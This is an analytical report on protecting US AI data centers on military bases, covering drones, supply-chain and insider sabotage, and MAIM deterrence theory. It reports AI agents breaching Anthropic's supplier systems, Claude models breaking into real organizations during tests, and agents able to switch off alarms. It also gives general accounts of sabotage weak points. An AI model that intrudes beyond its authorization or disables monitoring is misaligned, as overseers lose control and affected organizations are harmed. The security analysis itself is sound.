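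Iran also had reasons beyond ease of attack for choosing its targets. RUSI points out that Chinese companies such as Alibaba have data centers in the region too, and that hitting one of those could also have scared off investors. But an American company was more attractive because of its importance to the US stock market. The attacks also used up scarce air defense missiles. American and Israeli forces, which had far better access to Iranian airspace, used both physical attacks and cyberattacks against Iran's digital infrastructure.

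Russia hacked Ukrainian communications long before its drones reached Kyiv's data centers. In December 2023, its hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. Kyivstar restored most services within about a week. The drones that destroyed Cosmonova's building did more lasting damage, which may be why Russia used them, but nobody has published evidence that stronger cyber defenses forced Russia to switch to drones. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex would fit displacement by target if there were evidence that Ukraine had first tried or seriously considered attacking the centers near Moscow.

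All three countries were already at war, so one more attack added little to the retaliation they could expect. With r at zero in the example, drones are worth 75 against an undefended site and the cyberattack is worth only 25. Strong air defenses cut the drones' value to 15, below the cyberattack's, but both are still worth doing, so a country in that position has little reason to choose between them.

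## Supply-chain, utility and insider sabotage

A rival at peace with the United States has good reason to prefer an attack that could pass for an accident. It could tamper with a pump before delivery, damage a power line miles from the site, or recruit someone who already has a badge. Fences and air defenses don't stop the first two and do little to stop the third. In the earlier example, a rival that expects to hide its role needs only a 5 percent chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, so defenders would have to close these routes almost completely to deter it.

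### Foreign parts and long waits

A data center's owner buys chips, servers, pumps, transformers and software from hundreds of companies, which have their own suppliers. Parts for a data center at Fort Bliss come from the same factories as parts for a private campus. Gate guards can search a delivery truck for a bomb, but they can't tell whether the circuit board inside a pump matches its design.

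Some of these parts are very hard to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives two figures for the wait for transformers, over two years and more than four. Its figures are estimates combined from several sources, and the wait depends on the transformer's size. The institute counts only two American plants that can build the large units a big data center needs, and it says China produces over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel.

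Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to Harris and Harris (2025) in *America's Superintelligence Project*, TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona, but in early 2025 it still did almost all of its packaging, which joins a chip to its memory and connections, in Taiwan. They also expect China to send scarce generators and transformers to its own data centers first, without announcing it. American buyers would see only longer delays, which would look like an ordinary shortage.

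Supply-chain sabotage can also defeat dispersal, which worked well against drones. Five campuses in five states could all stop on the same day if they used the same faulty controller.

### Known cases of tampering

The clearest case of sabotaged hardware is from Lebanon, where thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded within minutes of one another in September 2024. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them to the group through front companies. Hezbollah had reportedly put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing.

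The United States has done something similar for espionage. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the NSA intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added surveillance devices and sent it on.

The public evidence of Chinese hardware tampering is weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards sold by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2019 the US government took a Chinese-made transformer bound for a federal substation in Colorado and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories for examination, but has never published the findings.

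Software tampering is much better documented. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. The department has some of the best guards in the country, but they could not protect it from a compromised update. The Russians used their access for spying, though they could have used some of it to shut systems down.

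Luck sometimes plays a large part in finding such code. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in a free compression tool used worldwide. An anonymous contributor had spent more than two years working toward the access needed to add it.

### The Gladstone AI report

Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on the dangers of AI. For their report they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and researchers at AI companies. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with some of the former soldiers and intelligence officers.

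One of the former soldiers estimated that equipment costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The data center's security chief said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers removed the details from the published version and say cheap additions to the building would block the simplest forms of the attack.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because the witnesses are anonymous, the method is secret and nobody tried the attack. People who spent their careers on sabotage may also overestimate how easy it would be for others. TIME's headline, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, goes further than the evidence, since the brothers describe one visit in detail and say security varies widely between data centers. But the repair estimate is plausible. Amazon's damaged buildings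 in the Gulf were still out of service after six months, although that was partly because of a war.

In their section on supply chains, Harris and Harris write that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics. They support this serious claim with thin evidence, a story from the Christian Broadcasting Network. They are more convincing about a small chip that monitors each server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of these chips, so a flaw in them could affect almost every large AI company. In June 2025, CISA warned that hackers were exploiting a flaw in software that runs on such chips.

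Some of the disagreement is in the report itself. The brothers think most executives at AI companies underestimate foreign spies, but a former OpenAI researcher told them that his old bosses understood the danger. He said they expected only a mild punishment for poor security and worried more about falling behind. If he is right, better information won't fix the problem, but penalties in a lease or a law might.

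The report also recommends preparing for a government-backed project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A month earlier, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, had argued against such a project because rivals would notice and might sabotage it. Their objection doesn't affect the report's findings about data centers, which also apply to commercial sites.

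A former intelligence official told the brothers that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No American company could do that, and the brothers say "we shouldn't expect to be able to build an impenetrable fortress." They want security good enough to make attacks traceable, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. Alarmed as they are, they therefore rely on deterrence by punishment as well as denial.

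Its most useful advice for the Army is to have people with experience of sabotage review data center designs before construction, because the brothers think companies probably can't upgrade a finished data center to resist the most capable states. The projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway are still early enough for such a review.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic runs a program that lets outsiders test its security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents exploited weaknesses in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and office work. Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

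Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, a spokesperson said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The agents reached some business contacts and basic account records, but Anthropic says they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

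The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to the minimum, as good research practice requires. Alarming results help Cathedral sell its security tools, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, gave the most independent view when he reviewed the draft report for The Washington Post. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that he thought the problems were real and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

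Neither account suggests that the agents could have shut down a data center. But a foreign intelligence service could use salaries and meeting transcripts to decide whom to recruit, or to learn when an important training run would start. Moving Anthropic's servers to a base would not have prevented this, because the weak software belonged to suppliers.

Those suppliers also have their own suppliers. In an earlier case, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and from there to Mercor's supplier LiteLLM. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from a fourth company, Delve, and few customers check that far down the supply chain.

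### Power lines, gas, water and fiber

Utilities reach a campus over routes too long to guard. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states and lists electricity and water, along with chips and skilled workers, among the resources a rival could attack to weaken a country's AI.

Two of the bases on the Army's new list have already had substation attacks nearby. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, next to Fort Bragg, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some for four days. Two years later, investigators had announced no arrests. On Christmas Day 2022, two men damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, in the same county as Joint Base Lewis-McChord, and more than 14,000 customers lost power. Prosecutors said the men wanted a blackout so they could burgle a business. A foreign intelligence service would be at least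 as capable of such an attack as these two burglars.

The damage has so far been limited, partly because utilities can often reroute power. The 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California caused no major blackout, although repairs took 27 days. But Metcalf's customers were spread over a wide area, and a utility would find it much harder to reroute a gigawatt to a single campus, particularly if only one or two lines lead there.

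The Army prefers to have a power plant beside each data center, which helps because saboteurs would find a plant and substation inside the base's fence harder to reach than a transmission line. A developer can also build its own plant on private land, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but the Army is making on-site power almost a condition of the lease.

An on-site gas plant still needs a pipeline, and the equipment that keeps gas moving through it may be far from the base. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas supplies failed along with the power grid, and plants that could otherwise have run had no fuel. The plant itself also becomes a target. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that gas turbines were sold out across the market, so a wrecked turbine could take years to replace.

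The Army wants developers to avoid aquifers and use sources such as recycled industrial water, according to Cook. This protects local wells, but the water may have to be piped from a treatment plant outside the base, which would be harder to guard than a well inside the fence. Closed cooling loops reduce the problem because they need little new water once they are full.

Fiber-optic cables are just as exposed. The Metcalf attackers cut some before they started shooting. A training run inside one campus could continue without an outside connection, but customers would lose access to any models running there. Companies often buy a second connection for this reason, then find that both cables run through the same trench or across the same bridge.

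### Whose load comes first

The Army's offer requires backup power for 14 days if the grid fails, but news reports differ on who gets it. Cook reports that power must stay on at the leased site. Udinmwen (2026) says in *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* that the developer must keep the base running.

Suppose the base draws 50 megawatts and the data center 1,000. If the developer stores only enough fuel to run the base for 14 days, that fuel would run both for 16 hours. Running both for 14 days would take 21 times as much, or about 25 million gallons if it were diesel. At $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $100 million, excluding the tanks, which is only 0.2 percent of the price of a $50 billion campus.

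A new Pentagon rule sharpens the conflict. Cook reports that most US bases will have to be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. If a commander set aside 90 days of fuel for the base from that larger stock, the data center would have about 10 days of power instead of 14. The Air Force has already reserved the right of first refusal on electricity from dedicated plants during an outage. An Army commander would presumably put the base's hospital and communications ahead of a commercial training run.

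In a long outage, a data center on a base could therefore be worse off than one on private land with the same amount of fuel, since nobody else would have a claim on the private owner's generators. But utilities and fuel suppliers might restore service to a base sooner. The lease should specify the order in which loads lose power and who pays to refill the tanks. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a federal body to coordinate the industries that data centers depend on. That body could settle some of these priorities before an emergency.

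### Screening the people inside

Thousands of people work on a big campus before it opens, and any of them could plant something in it. Soviet workers who helped build a new US embassy in Moscow hid listening devices inside its concrete. The United States stopped work in 1985, and American crews later had to rebuild the top floors. The Army's preferred Top Secret campuses would probably prevent this, because the ICD 705 standard requires a security plan for construction. The large commercial sites have no such rule, and where the Air Force moves its fence to leave a site outside the base, construction crews won't go through the base's basic check.

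Commercial screening usually covers identity, criminal record and past jobs. In 2024 KnowBe4, a cybersecurity training company, hired a North Korean who had stolen an American's identity. He passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. US prosecutors say a single scheme placed North Koreans at more than 300 American companies.

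For a security clearance, investigators also look into a person's finances and foreign contacts and talk to people who know them, and the government now keeps checking records after it grants the clearance. A Defense Department study by Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Millions of people hold clearances, so the known failure rate is tiny. The true rate is unknown because the count leaves out spies who were never caught. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, on and off, for more than 20 years before he was caught.

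Clearances are also meant mainly to protect secrets. In September 2013, a Navy contractor with a clearance and a valid pass killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, a guarded military base.

Nuclear reliability programs also watch for changes in behavior. Staff who handle nuclear weapons or bomb-grade material have regular medical and psychological reviews and random drug tests, and their supervisors must report worrying conduct. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the military removed roughly 3 to 5 percent of the people in its program each year. Few of them were dangerous, but the removals suggest that a single check at hiring misses a lot.

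Insiders have sabotaged even nuclear plants. In August 2014, someone inside Belgium's Doel nuclear plant deliberately wrecked a turbine, shutting one reactor for more than four months. Investigators have never publicly identified the culprit, although only people with approved access could have reached the equipment. This may be the best available comparison for a data center, because the damage was to ordinary machinery and the lost output cost far more than the sabotage itself could have cost.

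Harris and Harris worry about the large share of AI researchers who are Chinese nationals, but add that China also recruits US citizens. Excluding people by nationality would deprive companies of many of their best researchers, and it would not have stopped Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Gekker and colleagues call for vetting designed for access to sensitive AI systems, which could focus on the few hundred people able to do the most harm. In June 2026 the White House offered to help willing companies with vetting, whether or not they lease federal land.

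Better screening reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose 5,000 people work on a site and, after ordinary screening, one in 10,000 would help a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one such person works there is 39 percent. Screening that removes three-quarters of these people lowers the chance to 12 percent. If one of them were enough to make an attack succeed, that would still be well above the 5 percent chance of success that would tempt a rival with no fear of retaliation.

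### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, about two days after he allegedly installed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag.

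He pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On November 24 a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

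The employee is accused of unauthorized recording, not sabotage. If the allegation is true, he got into a restricted room after more than a year at the company, and an internal search found the device fairly quickly. A base perimeter in Texas or Ohio would not have protected an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI's staff make many of the decisions a rival would want to hear.

### Controls that work

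Most of the useful controls limit how much damage one bad part or one disloyal person can do. A company can use nearly all of them on private land, but a government landlord can require them in the lease and send inspectors to check.

| Route | What a base changes | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered parts | Almost nothing | Testing, spares, parts from different makers |
| Bad software updates | Nothing | Installing updates in stages, manual controls |
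| Power and gas | Some protection if the plant and fuel are inside the fence, but the base may have first claim | Stored fuel, separate lines, spare transformers |
| Water and fiber | Little | Storage tanks, separate routes |
| Construction crews | Some protection, mainly at Top Secret sites | Supervision and inspection during building |
| Staff and contractors | Little, unless the base does the vetting | Two-person rules, separation of duties |

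Testing works best where there are few parts to test. If someone has tampered with 10 of 100,000 servers, testing 1,000 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of including one of the 10, and the test might not detect the problem. If the saboteur needs 1,000 bad servers to do serious harm, the same sample is almost certain to include at least one. A company should therefore sample its servers but test every transformer and cooling controller, since one bad transformer or controller could do much more damage than one bad server.

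Spares are cheap compared with the downtime they can prevent. If a $50 billion campus loses $27 million for each idle day, as estimated earlier, losing a transformer that feeds a tenth of it and takes two years to replace would cost about $2 billion. A spare might cost $10 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is more than 0.5 percent. Several companies could share a stock of spares if they agreed on standard designs.

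Duplicate supplies help only if one event can't disable both. Two power lines on the same towers can fail together, as can two pumps that receive the same software update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but a saboteur could try to do the same. Installing updates on a small part of the site first and waiting a few days would catch many such problems, although attackers can delay the harm until every machine has the update.

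A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive task, such as working on the main cooling controls. Nuclear weapons crews have used such rules for decades, and Doel's operator introduced one in parts of the plant after the sabotage. If each worker has a one in 10,000 chance of being disloyal, a random pair has a one in 100 million chance of both being disloyal. Real pairs are less reliable because colleagues learn to trust each other and stop watching. Rotating the pairs helps, as does limiting the rule to a few tasks, since people evade rules that double their work.

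Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a dangerous change and approve it. The engineer who writes an update for the pumps shouldn't be able to install it, and the person who orders spare parts shouldn't sign off on their inspection. Companies should apply the same rule to AI agents that help run a data center, so that an agent that can adjust the cooling can't also switch off the alarms. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organizations in three incidents during its own tests. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on attacks by AIs against the systems that host them among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

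## Whether strong defenses could provoke larger or earlier attacks

Some experts think an AI campus that nobody could enter, hack or bomb could make war more likely, because a rival that could no longer sabotage it might do something worse. The worry comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will keep one another from dominating AI by threatening sabotage.

### Why MAIM needs vulnerable data centers

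Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds. Those rivals could start by secretly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

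Base siting is meant to help the United States deter a rival from attacking, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the rival deters the United States from racing ahead in AI. The rival's threat works only if American data centers are fairly easy to damage, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against fortifying them. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses so that the United States and the Soviet Union each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. They also want large data centers built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

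Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give narrower advice in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They tell states to avoid hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation", which presumably still allows fences and guards. But they think that if a state hardens its AI project while refusing to negotiate or let others see what it is doing, its rivals could reasonably take that as proof of hostile intent.

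### From blocked drones to missiles

The objection to strong defenses is that they stop small attacks and so remove a rival's milder options. If the rival also believes that losing the AI race means losing its independence, it would then have to accept defeat, strike harder, or strike before the defenses are ready.

The earlier formula can show when this happens. A successful attack was worth 100 to the rival in the earlier examples. Suppose a frightened rival values it at 200, and a missile strike has a 0.95 chance of success, costs 15 and carries expected retaliation of 150 because it would openly hit American soil. Strong defenses cut the drones' chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 and the cyberattack's from 0.3 to 0.1, but do nothing against missiles.

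| Rival | Defenses | Drones | Cyberattack | Missiles | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (V = 100) | Weak | 45 | 15 | −70 | Drones |
| Ordinary (V = 100) | Strong | −15 | −5 | −70 | No attack |
| Frightened (V = 200) | Weak | 125 | 45 | 25 | Drones |
| Frightened (V = 200) | Strong | 5 | 5 | 25 | Missiles |

Defenses that deter an ordinary rival lead a frightened one to attack with missiles. The rival switches to missiles when V exceeds about 176, so the outcome depends heavily on how much it fears losing.

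Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without numbers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They argue that if leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable". They imagine a state firing on a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training a powerful AI there. They still don't reject deterrence, because they think an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

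States have attacked despite poor odds. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought waiting would be worse. Karl Mueller of RAND uses this example in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel the same way.

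But whether the rival uses missiles also depends on the retaliation it expects. If the expected retaliation is 200 instead of 150, the missile strike is worth −25 even to the frightened rival. The figure would probably be high. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China's long-range missiles don't seem to allow a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. An American president might have to decide how to respond before the warheads landed. Stronger defenses are therefore most likely to cause a larger attack if the rival doubts that the United States would respond to one.

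### Attacking before the defenses are ready

A rival might also attack early. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that it will need to stop the United States. A successful attack is worth 200 if the need arises and nothing otherwise. A drone attack today on a weakly defended site is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 − 35 = 13. Waiting to see whether the need arises is worth 0.3 × (0.8 × 200 − 35) = 37.5, so the rival waits.

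Suppose the United States announces strong defenses that will be ready in two years. Waiting is then worth only 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, because missiles will be the best option left, so attacking today becomes the better choice. With these numbers, the announcement provokes an early attack if the rival thinks there is more than a 26 percent chance that it will need to attack.

The calculation holds only if damage done today would still matter when the race is decided. That is doubtful for a single building, which the owner could probably repair within months. It is more plausible for a campus that holds much of a country's computing and is about to start an important training run.

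The closest historical test is Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack would no longer work. Hardening had created the predicted pressure to attack early. But Israel did not bomb Iran's plants that year, and the attack on Fordow came only in 2025, with the huge American bombs described earlier. The case gives some support to the fear of a larger attack and less to the fear of an earlier one.

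The most dangerous period would be after the chips arrive and before the defenses work. The base projects could easily have such a gap if they depend on Golden Dome. The Army could avoid a gap in cheaper defenses by requiring tenants to install mesh and arrange counter-drone cover before they install the chips.

### Whether a rival would attack at all

Many critics of MAIM doubt that a rival would attack data centers at all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that governments regard training an AI as normal but bombing a data center as outrageous. They put China only about six months behind the United States at the time. China might stay close by stealing models, and a country that expects to keep up has little reason to start a war.

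RAND's Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country wins. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see a gradual contest and no approaching moment of defeat. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection as Karl Mueller's chapter, argues that even AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear power, because the nuclear power could hide its submarines and move its launchers. If Chinese leaders agree, V stays close to 100 and strong defenses deter them.

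However, a rival would act on what it believes about AGI, and those beliefs could change quickly. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military. He acknowledges that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment. Executives' claims to investors that the winner will control the future may frighten Beijing more than a jammer at Fort Bliss would.

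Other critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman argued in March 2025 that giving up an AI program hurts a country about as much as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. They also noted that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a California research institute that favors halting advanced AI, reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

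Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful too. They argue that threats could steer a country racing to develop AI away from its most dangerous methods, such as letting AIs design their successors without human oversight, and would force it to spend money on defenses.

If sabotage only delays an AI project, a rival loses less when defenses block it, which weakens the argument that hardening data centers provokes larger or earlier attacks. But the limited effect of sabotage also puts pressure on rivals to launch larger attacks, even when data centers are undefended. MIRI expects that states would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, because delaying a project would not be enough to deter a country that hoped to dominate the world.

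Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if those attacks occur, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described.

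These are one researcher's personal estimates. They imply a 42 percent chance of serious attacks and a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to a wider war. But Delaney counts cyberattacks, so most of the 42 percent need not involve explosives. One commenter on his essay put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at 95 percent and of direct strikes at about 20 percent. Another thought Delaney's first figure was much too high.

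Delaney also lists what the United States should do depending on which outcome it prefers:

| | If MAIM is better than an American race | If an American race is better than MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Build them in remote places, apart from critical military or civilian sites | Harden them in advance and prepare to spread training over many sites |
| Cyber security | Stop short of level 5 | Not listed |
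| Chinese beliefs | Make China more worried about the dangers of a race | Persuade China that it has nothing to fear from an American lead |
| Attacks | Prepare plans for halting a rival's AI project | Promise severe retaliation |

Base siting doesn't fully belong on either list. China could hardly sabotage a data center at Fort Bliss without seeming to attack the Army. Dugway is remote, but it is still a military test range. Yet building a few giant campuses on bases also concentrates training instead of spreading it over many sites. If both lists are sensible, putting the largest training centers on active bases is a poor choice for either goal unless the added fear of retaliation matters a great deal.

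### Thieves, terrorists and wartime enemies

Leaving data centers open to sabotage for the sake of stability would also expose them to attackers who have other aims. Iran hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf during a war that was not about AI. The men who attacked substations near Tacoma wanted to rob a business. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China might attack American AI to pressure Washington or weaken the US economy, even if nobody was close to superintelligence.

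Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this point, because they want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue groups. For computer networks, that would mean roughly the level 3 security discussed earlier. A similar middle level is harder to arrange for an electrical transformer, because a rifle can do the same damage whether a burglar or a spy fires it.

A rough calculation shows why the provocation argument still deserves attention. Suppose ordinary attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of doing $5 billion of damage to a campus. Hardening that prevented all of it would save an average of $100 million a year. If a war between nuclear powers would cost $10 trillion, hardening would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such a war by more than one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate a change that small, and hardening could just as easily lower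 the chance of war by preventing a drone attack that would have led Washington to retaliate.

### What a rival can tell from outside

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 how two states that only want to be safe can still frighten each other. The steps one state takes to protect itself often make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis called this the security dilemma. He thought it was mildest when defense was easier than attack and when each side could tell the other's defensive measures from offensive ones.

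Guards and jammers are easy to recognize as defensive. Mueller observes that most measures for protecting AI add little offensive power, unlike tanks or bombers. But a rival that can see the fence from space can't tell whether the chips behind it are being used to answer customers' questions, train a better coding assistant or design weapons.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, think this is unusually hard for AI because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by examining code and data that governments and companies want to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to mark military AI systems, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja mention using AI to inspect data centers and devices to verify where chips are. No such arrangement covers the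 leased sites.

Without inspections, a rival has to guess from other clues whether a data center is commercial or part of a national project. A center looks commercial if it has many paying customers, an ordinary gate and the level of security an insurer would require. It looks like a national project if it serves a single developer, cuts its outside connections and has a missile battery beside it, because no company would buy that much protection for an ordinary business. The rival can also read the owner's statements. OpenAI's plans for frontier training in Ohio would give China reason to worry about the campus even if it had no visible defenses.

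Placing a data center on a military base makes it harder for foreign analysts to tell whether the military uses it. An analyst who sees one at Edwards may reasonably assume that it does, and at Fort Bliss that would be partly right. Moving the base fence to leave a tenant outside weakens the tenant's physical protection but makes the site look more like a business. The Army could make its own use clearer by putting its servers in a separate building with separate power and publicly identifying that building.

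### Small defenses and large ones

Defenses differ greatly in how many options they take away from a rival.

| Measure | What it stops | What the rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, jammers and mesh | Intruders on foot and a few small drones | Hack the site, cut its power or send a larger raid |
| Level 5 cyber security | Theft and hacking by leading states | Use drones or missiles, with less idea of what it is hitting |
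| A missile battery on constant alert | A handful of missiles | Fire more missiles or use another route |
| Buried chips, months of stored power and secret backup sites | Nearly everything short of a major war | Very little |

Jammers and mesh are the least likely to provoke anyone, because a major power that wanted to stop a training run would still have several ways to do it, and a commercial owner has reason to want protection from criminals. The measures in the last row would worry a frightened rival most, especially if the owner also refused all inspections.

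Level 5 cyber security is the difficult case because it blocks cyber sabotage, the least violent kind, and hides the project from foreign spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticizes MAIM on the related ground that rivals may not see each other's progress clearly enough to know when to act. A rival that can't see the project's progress may assume the worst. Inspections or regular reports on the size of training runs could give rivals some of the information their spies can no longer collect.

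The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which MAIM's supporters cite, also treated small and large defenses differently. It banned nationwide missile defense but let each side keep 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a later protocol reduced the limit to one site. The American site, in North Dakota, protected missile silos. Golden Dome is much closer to the nationwide defense the treaty banned, and China and Russia have jointly called it destabilizing. They are mainly concerned about their nuclear weapons, and would be even if every data center were on private land.

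Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that peace depended on each side knowing it could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry to discourage conflict, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

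Whether defending a data center seems provocative depends on what one thinks it most resembles. Hardened missile silos reassured rivals because a country that could still retaliate after an attack had no need to fire first. Rivals were alarmed by nationwide missile defense, which might have let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. If AI progress is gradual, a data center is more like a port or a power station, and protecting it shouldn't alarm rivals much. If one training run could produce a decisive military advantage, protecting that run is closer to building a nationwide missile defense.

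### Evidence that a rival was provoked

The attacks of 2026 can't settle whether strong defenses provoke larger or earlier attacks, because none of the attackers appears to have been racing to strike before a new defense was ready. The lack of a known Chinese strike on an American AI campus isn't reassuring either, because the strongest defenses don't exist yet. MIRI has asked why the great powers aren't already openly sabotaging each other's AI projects. The most likely answer is that neither China nor the United States believes it is about to lose everything.

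An attack on a well-defended site would not prove that the defenses provoked it, because the government will probably give the best defenses to the most important campuses, which a rival would want to attack anyway. Timing would be stronger evidence. If a rival struck a campus a month before its missile battery became operational and ignored similar campuses with no battery planned, the battery would be a plausible cause of the attack.

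The rival's preparations could give earlier warning. China has built full-size outlines of American warships in its western desert, apparently as missile targets. A mock data hall with rows of cooling units would suggest planning for a larger attack, particularly if it appeared soon after the United States announced new defenses. A Chinese long-range missile designed to be recognizably non-nuclear would suggest the same.

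Official complaints are weaker evidence, because a government that wants American data centers to stay easy targets has reason to call their defenses provocative whether or not it feels threatened by them. Records of private discussions would be much better evidence, but they may stay secret for decades. In the meantime, companies and intelligence agencies could count how often foreign states probe each large site, starting before the defenses go up. Without the earlier counts, nobody will be able to tell whether an increase came from the defenses or from the growing importance of AI.
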